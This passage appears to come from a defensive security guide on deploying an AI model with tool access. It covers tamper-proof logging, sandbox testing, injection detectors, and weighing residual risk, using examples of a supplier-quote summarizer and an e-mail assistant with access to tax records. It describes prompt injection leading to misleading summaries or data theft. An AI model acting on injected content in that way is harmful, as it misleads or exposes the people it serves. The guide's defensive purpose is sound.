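5. Log the user's request, every tool call and every action the limits blocked, in a place the assistant cannot change.
6. Test the limits without involving the model. From inside the sandbox, try to open a forbidden file and connect to a blocked address. Both attempts should fail every time, including after an update.
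7. Add detectors, and choose a model that resists injection well in this kind of work. They are most useful against harm that the limits allow, such as a misleading summary.

The owner must then decide whether to accept the remaining risk. David C advises that a system whose security cannot tolerate this risk may not be a good use for a language model. For the supplier quotes, the worst likely result is a wrong price or delivery date in the summary, which the owner can check against the originals before placing an order.

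An assistant that reads all incoming e-mail, can read the tax records and sends replies without approval is much riskier, because it meets all three conditions for data theft. The owner could make it safer by removing its access to the tax records and sending the replies themselves. If the work only makes sense with full access and no supervision, and a single leak would be unacceptable, the owner should not give that work to an assistant.
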